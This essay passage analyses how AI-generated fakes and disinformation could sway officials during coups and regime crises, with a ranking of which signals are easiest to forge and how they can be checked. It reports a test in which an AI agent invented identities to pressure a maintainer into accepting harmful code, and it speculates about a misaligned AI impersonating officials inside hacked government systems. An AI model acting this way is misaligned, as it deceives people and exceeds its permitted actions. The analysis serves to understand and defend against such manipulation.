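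The appeal failed. Security forces took control of the prison that afternoon and moved the inmates elsewhere. Most of the posts calling for a march had almost no readers, and the most popular had 46,000 views and about 3,500 likes. Even if every viewer had been a different Iranian, about one in 2,000 of Iran's roughly 90 million people would have seen it. A commander who came across it had no reason to think that his colleagues had too.

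The balcony videos did somewhat better, with 20,000 to 60,000 views each, but Fittarelli and colleagues suspect the operators may have paid to promote some posts. A protest song with AI imitations of three well-known Iranian singers had 466 views on YouTube when they wrote. Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025) that the campaign "never had any traction in real life".

The operators evidently lacked attention and trust, and an AI that could produce a thousand times as many videos would not automatically gain either. Their one large success came when established news organisations and a foreign minister shared the prison video. But the campaign targeted the public, so its failure is weaker evidence about whether a fake could persuade a minister. The campaign also continued after it was exposed. Researchers at Clemson University told CBS News about a coordinated network within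 days of the prison strike, and the accounts were still posting in the autumn. Citizen Lab sent X a list of them on 30 September 2025 and had received no reply when it published its findings in October.

Citizen Lab could not prove who ran the network, but it rated it highly likely that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was responsible. It rated the likelihood of US government involvement as medium-high and that of any other government as low. Israel's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (2025).

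Much of the case for Israeli involvement depends on timing. Citizen Lab argues that the operators must have known about the strike in advance to post a video while bombs were still falling. But the video appeared 48 minutes after the first explosion, which may be long enough to animate an old photograph, and Citizen Lab accepts that a professional team could conceivably have worked that fast. A second, professionally edited video appeared within an hour of the last bomb, which makes advance notice more likely. Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* reports that the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker separately found an Israeli-funded campaign that used invented Iranians to promote Reza Pahlavi. This makes the attribution more plausible but does not show that the two campaigns were the same.

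### Iran's protests in January 2026

Supporters of both sides circulated AI videos during the protests of January 2026, when the authorities had shut down most of the internet. In the best known, an immense crowd marches at night by the light of mobile phones. According to the caption, the government had switched off the street lights to hide the number of protesters. DW's *Fact check* (2026) quotes its creator as saying she made the video with AI because the protests inspired her. Her post had more than 60 million views. Many people copied the video without mentioning AI, and one copy had more than 750,000 views.

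Government supporters shared a video of a huge crowd carrying a giant Iranian flag, in which a person seems to emerge from the cloth. They needed AI less than the protesters did, because the state could hold real rallies openly and let photographers attend. The fact-checker Farhad Souzanchi told DW that the authorities supplied placards and transport.

*AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found seven AI videos of the protests, made by both sides, with about 3.5 million views in total. That total cannot include the phone-light march video, so it greatly understates how many people saw such fakes. One of the seven showed women smashing a Basij militia vehicle.

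Other clips were genuine but came from elsewhere. A video of a man tearing down a flag circulated as proof that protesters had captured one of the Guards' headquarters. Someone had filmed it in Nepal the previous September, and the people in it were wearing summer clothes. A real capture would have been among the strongest signals of the month, because the Guards would have lost a building they had good reason to defend.

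Real crowds had filled Iranian cities, so the phone-light video mainly exaggerated something true. It probably reached few of the officials who had to decide whether to stay, since most Iranians were offline. A NewsGuard analyst told Chopra that foreign users were making videos to promote their own accounts of events. The fakes were more likely to influence people outside Iran, including those deciding whether to help the protesters. Donald Trump had been talking for days about coming to their aid. If fake videos of the crowds had helped persuade a foreign government to act, its action would still have been a real signal to officials in Tehran.

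### A coup in France

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated video of a reporter announcing a coup in France. Standing in front of an angry crowd, the reporter cited unofficial information about a coup led by an unnamed colonel and the possible fall of President Emmanuel Macron. French farmers were protesting at the time, which made the scene somewhat plausible. The video had 13 million views, according to Euronews' *Ein Putsch in Frankreich?* (2025).

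The following Sunday, an African head of state sent Macron a private message asking what was going on and saying he was very worried. Macron at first laughed about it, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. The video had appeared five days earlier, and a successful coup would have been major news worldwide by then. But a coup attempt had just failed in Benin, so the sender may have had reason to take such news more seriously than a European leader would.

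The video could not have fooled French officials, who could see Macron at work. It did fool at least one senior person who had less contact with events in Paris and was used to coups. When Macron tried to get the video removed, Facebook told him it did not break the rules, and it stayed online until French journalists contacted its creator, who then deleted it.

The creator said he had wanted to earn money from advertising and had made seven euros, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). He told Le Monde that he was sorry and had not meant to get into politics, but told AFP that he had also wanted to scare people. He reached far more people than PRISONBREAK did with 53 accounts. An AI that wanted to spread alarm could therefore get help from people who share its videos for money or amusement without knowing where they came from.

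### False news and real prices

False reports can produce real signals, such as a fall in stock prices. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, after the agency and the White House denied the story. On 22 May 2023, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter, partly through an account that posed as Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and soon recovered, and the local fire department confirmed there had been no explosion.

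The hackers in 2013 needed one sentence and no picture. The market may have fallen further that time because traders trusted the agency's account, though an injured president is also more alarming than smoke near an office building. In both cases the market recovered quickly because thousands of people near the White House and the Pentagon could see that nothing had happened. Bystanders could not disprove a false report of a secret split in the cabinet this way.

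An official who sees both the rumour and the fall in prices it caused may count the same lie twice. Suppose the deputy minister puts the chance of collapse at 20% and treats the rumour and the price fall as independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Her estimate rises to 50%, just above her break-even point of 48%, so she leaves the government even though nothing has happened to it. The price fall is real and she can confirm it, which makes the rumour more believable.

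A faked bank queue can also produce a real one. The PRISONBREAK operators told Iranians to withdraw their money while showing them a video of other people doing so. If enough people had obeyed, real queues would have formed and the video would have become roughly accurate.

### Voices of officials

In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. An American official said the attempts were unsophisticated and had failed. But the State Department didn't warn its embassies until more than two weeks after the impostor had set up an account.

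Private fakes like this one reach only the people whose choices matter, so nobody else can contradict them. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, Erdoğan could answer the rumour that he was fleeing to Germany by appearing on television, but Rubio could not correct messages he didn't know about. One weakness of private fakes is that they cannot create common knowledge. A foreign minister who believed the caller would still not have known what the other two had heard.

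An imitated voice also removes the usual reason for trusting a signal that is risky to send. A general who announces that he has changed sides risks a court martial, so listeners take the announcement as evidence that he expects his new side to win. A forger who copies his voice doesn't take that risk, but listeners who believe the recording will give it the same weight.

The forgery may still harm the general. Suppose he has the deputy minister's payoffs, and the forgery makes the president suspect him, which lowers the value to him of staying with a government that survives from +2 to −6. His break-even probability then falls from 48% to 24%, and a loyal general might defect because of a false report that he had already defected. General Momin's break with Najibullah also began when Najibullah moved against him, although no forgery was involved.

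### Fake people who agree with one another

People decided to deceive in all these cases, even when AI produced the material. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a case in August 2026 in which AI agents made that decision. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that it ran 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

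Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its task and had wrongly concluded that the maintainer's project would help. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. It cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was acting in a fictional setting, or how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. The case therefore supports only the claim that a current model can invent people to win an argument when this seems useful for its task.

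The effect on one bystander is more directly relevant to officials. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he began to doubt his conclusion after two accounts disagreed with him. He did not know that one agent controlled both accounts. He then ran the code safely and found that he had been right.

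Demir had the evidence in front of him and knew how to read it, but two apparently independent opinions still made him waver. A minister judging whether a government will survive has much poorer evidence. When three colleagues repeat the same driver's story, it at least came from a real driver, but an AI agent can invent the witnesses as well as the story. It can also answer objections, which the PRISONBREAK accounts rarely had to do.

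Strangers often work together on software projects, however, while ministers usually know one another, so an agent would find it harder to invent a plausible general than a plausible programmer. It might do better inventing people whom ministers consult but seldom meet, such as foreign bankers, journalists and analysts.

### The six cues compared

Based on these cases, the table roughly ranks the cues by how useful they would be to a forger trying to deceive officials, starting with the most useful. The ranking therefore depends most on whether an insider would believe the fake.

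| Cue | Cost of a believable fake | Time needed to disprove it | Would an insider believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defections by colleagues | Low | Minutes if the colleague appears in public, far longer if the claim is that he has defected secretly | Often |
| Patron withdrawal | Low | Hours for a forged announcement, perhaps months for a supposed secret decision | Sometimes, unless he has his own contacts with the patron |
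| Crowds | Very low | Minutes for people nearby, days for others | Rarely in the same city, more easily elsewhere |
| Capital flight | Low for a rumour, higher for a price | Minutes to days | Sometimes, though seldom at the central bank |
| State media | Low | Minutes, while the real channel is on the air | Rarely |
| Unpaid salaries | Low as a claim | Immediately, for anyone whose pay has arrived | Not about his own pay |

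Defections rank first among these signals because officials already hide what they think from their colleagues. A loyal general's denial that he has secretly defected does little to settle the matter, since a disloyal general would deny it too. A false report of a defection can also be enough to restart a stalled chain of real ones before anyone disproves it. Crowds are the easiest to fake, since a teenager can make a convincing one at home, but they rank third because so many officials can check by looking out of the window.

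Faking a patron's withdrawal has a similar advantage. In October 2025 an account on X claimed that Russia, which supports Mali's military government, had told its citizens to leave the country. It used an image imitating the Russian state outlet Sputnik, according to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*. The Russian embassy's quick denial discredited the announcement. But patrons profess support whether or not they expect a government to survive, so the denial gave an official in Bamako who already suspected that Russia was losing confidence little reason to change his mind. A president can ask the patron directly, as Marcos asked Laxalt, but a deputy minister usually can't.

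State media are low in the table because a false broadcast has to compete with the real one. The same network of accounts shared an AI video of a presenter on Burkina Faso's state television announcing that the junta was sending two infantry battalions to Tehran. The broadcaster disowned the video, but one post of it got more than 500,000 views. Foreigners may well have believed it, but an officer in the capital would have known whether two battalions were preparing to leave.

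Salaries come last because each official can privately and reliably check their own pay. A claim that some distant garrison has gone unpaid is more believable. The PRISONBREAK operators made a claim of this kind on 24 June 2025, when they posed as people whose pay was missing. Even these claims are limited, because another payday comes and most officials know someone in another ministry.

The order is based on a handful of cases, nearly all of which researchers or journalists exposed. The most convincing fakes may be missing from the record because nobody has recognised them. If private forgeries are the hardest to detect, for example, false defections pose a greater risk than the known cases suggest.

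The times in the table also assume that officials can communicate. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, fact-checkers have only about 30 minutes in a breaking story before old footage swamps the genuine material, and they rely on comparing witnesses' accounts. Iran's communications shutdown in January 2026 prevented such comparisons. It kept many fakes from reaching Iranians, but a provincial official who did receive one had lost most of his ways to disprove it.

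Most of the regime-crisis fakes described here show a government losing, a few exaggerate its support, and none shows an AI winning. An AI that wanted officials to join it might also exaggerate its own strength, such as by claiming to control a country's payment system. Coup plotters can make a false claim to the army's support come true, because officers who believe it join them. An AI would not gain control of the payment system just because officials believed it had control, unless they also stopped guarding the system.

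## Telling real signals from faked ones

An official who knows that fakes exist will trust every recording less, including the genuine ones. In the earlier example, a general announces a change of sides in 20% of collapses and 2% of recoveries, which raises a 20% estimate of collapse to 71%. Suppose forgers also release a fake announcement in 10% of crises, whatever the outcome. Officials will then hear an announcement in 28% of collapses and about 12% of recoveries, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 10. If the deputy minister cannot tell a real announcement from a fake, her estimate rises only to 37%, and she stays even if the announcement was genuine and she should have left.

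If one telephone call could settle whether the general really spoke, her average payoff would rise from about −2.5 to −0.3. She should make the call unless waiting for an answer would lower her payoff by more than about 2 points.

### Propaganda that everybody expects

This arithmetic leaves out her colleagues, who have heard the same recording and are discounting it in the same way. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*, Edmond (2007) asks whether a government can mislead people who reason perfectly and know that it may be misleading them. In his version of the simple global game, the government knows its own strength, meaning the share of people who must defect to topple it. Before people decide, it can secretly raise everyone's reading of that strength by the same amount, at a cost to itself. Edmond has in mind governments that pressure newspaper editors or force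 reluctant generals to stand on parade. People know that this happens, but they cannot see how much.

Suppose officials have the deputy minister's payoffs and their readings of the government's strength are typically off by 0.1. Suppose also that raising every reading by 0.1 is as bad for the government as losing another 5% of its officials. Without distortion, the government falls if its strength is below 0.52. With distortion, it falls only if its strength is below about 0.17, according to Edmond's equations.

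Governments weaker than 0.17 do not distort anything, because the effort would not save them. Those with a true strength between 0.17 and about 0.48 all distort just enough to look like 0.48. An official who reads 0.48 knows that the figure is probably inflated, but the true strength could be 0.2 or 0.45. She also knows that most of her colleagues have readings close to hers. In this example officials defect only if they read less than about 0.27, and only about 2% of them make an error large enough to get a reading that low. A government that 20% of its officials could topple is therefore safe, and she is right to stay even if she suspects how weak it is.

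The distortion is more effective when officials have better information. If the typical error in their readings were 0.5, the line would be about 0.46, not far below the original 0.52. If the error were 0.01, the line would be about 0.03. When readings vary widely, some officials get alarming ones whatever the government does, but when readings are precise, a small distortion lifts almost all of them above the point at which officials would leave. The effect depends on officials deciding separately. If they could act as a single body with precise information, they would bring down every government they had the power to bring down.

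Distortion can also backfire. If readings are very imprecise and each further bit of distortion is more burdensome than the last, the line rises towards 1, and the government would do better if it could credibly promise to leave the information alone. In Edmond's model, the government acts in secret. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a policymaker who intervenes openly to make an attack less attractive, and finds that when private information is imprecise, this helps a strong policymaker and hurts a weak one.

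The same equations apply if the challenger, rather than the government, distorts the readings. If a challenger could secretly lower every reading at the same cost, the line would rise from 0.52 to about 0.83, and a government that takes 80% of its officials to topple would fall. If distortion cost the challenger a fifth as much, which AI might make possible, the line would be about 0.95.

Those figures are probably too high for any real forger. Edmond's government knows its own strength, but a challenger, especially an AI, would have to guess how many officials it needed. It would also have to reach nearly all of them, which PRISONBREAK never came close to doing. And the model depends on distortion taking effort, which deters hopeless challengers. If faking were effortless, they would do it too, and officials who saw alarming videos in every crisis would have good reason to ignore them all.

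### Real evidence that people take for fake

Officials who ignore alarming videos will also ignore the true ones. This helps people with something to hide, an advantage that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". It requires no technology, since anyone can claim a recording is fake.

When Israel began bombing Tehran on 13 June 2025, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh, who work from Canada, expected the usual flood of old pictures with new captions. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that they found none that day, because residents had posted so many genuine pictures that nobody needed old ones. Instead, people wrongly rejected genuine images. Some said that a photograph taken in Tehran of a corpse in the rubble came from Syria. Many later dismissed an authentic video of a strike on a busy street, which threw cars into the air, as AI-generated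 propaganda for the regime.

Experts could not always settle such disputes. On 15 June Iranian state media released a video, possibly the same one, of a strike on Borhan Street in the north of the city. Alimardani and Gregory report that other evidence confirmed the strike and the casualties, yet some advanced detection tools found signs of generative AI in the video. BBC Verify and Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had doubts about the Evin clip, found no conclusive sign of fakery. Somebody had filmed the footage off a security monitor, so the file carried no data about its origin. An official who relied on the detection tools might have doubted a real attack nearby.

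The most commonly cited case is Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and went to Morocco to recover. On New Year's Eve, Gabonese viewers saw a short speech he had recorded there, in which he slurred his words and seemed unable to move his right arm. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a political rival, was among those who called it a deepfake, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*. A week later Kelly Ondo Obiang, the lieutenant whose men briefly seized the state radio, said the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, as Obangome (2019) reported in *Gabon arrests four military officers after coup attempt*.

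MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) concludes that the mere idea of deepfakes sped up the crisis. Forensic analysis never found any manipulation in the video, and the article attributes Bongo's odd appearance to make-up, illness and cosmetic surgery. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes the plotters' complaint that people were putting a patient on show after he had lost many of his physical and mental faculties, which implies they believed they had watched a real, sick man. The deepfake theory may have added to the general distrust, but there is no good evidence that it motivated the plotters.

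The government had made the theory easier to believe by saying little about Bongo's health and sometimes contradicting itself. In 2019 it also punished journalists who reported on the subject, including the Radio France Internationale correspondent, who lost his accreditation. At the end of that year some Gabonese still wondered whether an impostor was running the country, according to the campaigner Julie Owono in Politico's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019).

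Such suspicions also arise where the media are open. In September 2025, amid rumours about his health, many people said that a video of Donald Trump was a deepfake. Several experts concluded that nobody had used generative AI on it, according to EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns*. Google's detector found no watermark in the clip, but that rules out only tools that add one. Hundreds of American officials and reporters could see Trump in person that week, whereas few people in Libreville could visit Bongo in Rabat.

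### What an official can check, and how fast

Detection software is a poor first check. Alimardani and Gregory point out that most tools do badly on low-quality clips from social media, and that a score such as "73% likely" means little to someone who does not know how reliable the tool is. The tools also miss genuine footage with a false caption. An official in the capital has better checks that do not require examining the recording. Nobody seems to have timed officials making these checks, so the times in the table are estimates, and they assume a working telephone.

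| Cue | Independent check | Time | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patron withdrawal | Call a known contact at the patron's embassy, then ask the depot whether the last shipment came | About an hour for the call, days or weeks for shipments | A decision the embassy has not heard about |
| Capital flight | Ask a friend at the central bank for today's reserves, and two money changers for the street rate | An hour, in business hours | Whose money is leaving |
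| Unpaid salaries | Look at the payroll ledger, then call a sergeant in the unit | Minutes to a few hours | Whether there is money for next month |
| Crowds | Walk to the square, or ring two people who live beside it | Under an hour | Other cities |
| Defections by colleagues | Call the colleague on a number already in the address book, or go to see him | Minutes to an hour | A secret defection, which he would deny |
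| State media | Turn on the real channel and ring somebody in the studio | Minutes | Whether the presenter has a gun pointed at him |

Journalists use similar methods. In September 2026, Euronews fact-checkers examined AI videos of protests that had never happened. One showed a woman reporting from Portugal with a microphone bearing the logo of RTP, the public broadcaster. *Protesti, kuru nemaz nebija*, an article on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, describes how they exposed it. RTP said that no such woman worked there, and a map showed the river Tagus where the video had buildings. TikTok had labelled the videos as AI, but some viewers still believed they were real.

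Elites have to finish these checks before the coup is decided. In Gabon the government announced the plotters' arrest six hours after they took the radio station, according to BusinessDay. Turkey's 2016 coup attempt failed overnight, and the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow lasted three days. Most of the checks in the table take less than six hours. The exceptions are a patron's shipments, which may not be due for weeks, and the central bank, which is closed at night, when plotters often start. On the morning of the Gabonese attempt, the country's dollar bonds fell by about 3 cents on the dollar and recovered most of the loss before noon, too late to help officials choose a side.

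### Are the checks enough?

The record so far gives some reason to think that elites can tell real signals from faked ones. In May 2025 a man who made political videos urged the soldiers of Côte d'Ivoire to rise up, and an hour later he announced that a coup was under way. BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* reports that the gunfire in his second video came from the recent fighting between India and Pakistan. DAIDAC's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* records that a single post on X drew more than 312,600 views. No coup followed. An officer in Abidjan who was tempted to join could have phoned another barracks and learned that the soldiers there were not rebelling.

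But no coup was in progress that week, so the officer's call would have got a clear answer. Fakes are harder to check during a real coup. Hours after the first reports of Benin's attempted coup in December 2025, an X user posted a clip of civilians escorting masked soldiers, captioned with the date and the time to the minute. GhanaFact traced it to a TikTok video from Kenya. An official in Cotonou, the largest city, already knew that some soldiers had rebelled, but could not check every street to see whether the public had joined them.

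Blackouts stop people from phoning others to check what they hear. Iran's government had cut off most of the country's internet by 18 June 2025, and some connection returned on the 21st, so the blackout lasted longer than the whole Turkish coup attempt. One Tehran resident, who had little but state news, told Alimardani and Gregory's organisation that Israel had nothing to do with him, although Israeli strikes had killed a young poet and her family in his neighbourhood a few days earlier. Ministers have couriers and military lines that he lacked, but a provincial governor may be nearly as isolated as he was.

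Several checks may also lead back to one hidden source, just as three colleagues may all have heard a story from the same driver. If each of three independent checks would expose a forgery 80% of the time, a forgery gets past all three less than 1% of the time. But if the checks rely on the payroll ledger, the bank and the telephone exchange, and all three run on a network that the forger controls, the forgery may get past them 20% of the time. Human forgers rarely control that much. A misaligned AI that had broken into a government's systems might, and when the deputy minister called her colleague, it could answer in the colleague's voice.

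Some officials will act before the checks are finished. Suppose a deputy minister takes an hour to establish that a report of a defection is false, and meanwhile four colleagues believe it and leave. She should now leave too, even though she knows the report was false, because her check corrected her own estimate but not theirs. Edmond reports that distortion still works in his model when people also have high-quality private information that the government cannot manipulate, and a call to a trusted friend is information of that kind. Only a correction that everyone sees, such as Erdoğan's appearance on CNN Türk, changes what officials expect of one another.

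### Forged loyalty

Governments can forge signals too, and theirs may last longer. During the June 2025 war, Iranian state television showed AI-made pictures of Israeli F-35 fighters supposedly shot down by Iran. Officials repeated the claim until 10 July, when state television withdrew it and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". In the same month, a video spread in West Africa in which a military attaché said plotters had offered her €500,000 to kill Burkina Faso's ruler, Ibrahim Traoré. The video was AI-generated, according to DUBAWA's *2025 four ridiculous claims on coups in West Africa*. It is unclear who made it, but an officer who believed it would have thought Traoré's staff more loyal than the evidence justified.

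Forged pledges of loyalty are difficult to expose. A secretly disloyal general can't deny a forged video of himself pledging allegiance without revealing his treason, whereas a loyal general can call his colleagues to deny a false report that he has defected. A government could therefore stop a chain of defections by forging pledges from the men whose defection others were waiting for, and an AI that already controlled a government could do the same to keep its officials from defecting.

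### Agreed channels

Two people who expect trouble can agree in advance how they will recognise each other. Companies provide the best recent evidence that this works. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from someone imitating the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had just recommended to him, and the caller hung up. Earlier that year an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong grew suspicious of a message about a secret payment, but paid out about $25 million after seeing several colleagues he recognised on a video call. The forgers had arranged the call he relied on to check the message, and all the colleagues on it were deepfakes.

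States have used fixed channels for much longer. The Soviet Union and the United States set up a direct teletype line in 1963 and tested it constantly so that each side would trust it in a crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going only to help the ship.

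A channel of this kind proves who is speaking but not that he is telling the truth, since a colleague with a gun at his head can still give the right password. Setting one up is also riskier for officials in a dictatorship than it was for Ferrari's managers. A ruler who fears a coup has his secret police watch for generals who talk privately, and two commanders who had agreed on a password could be suspected of plotting.
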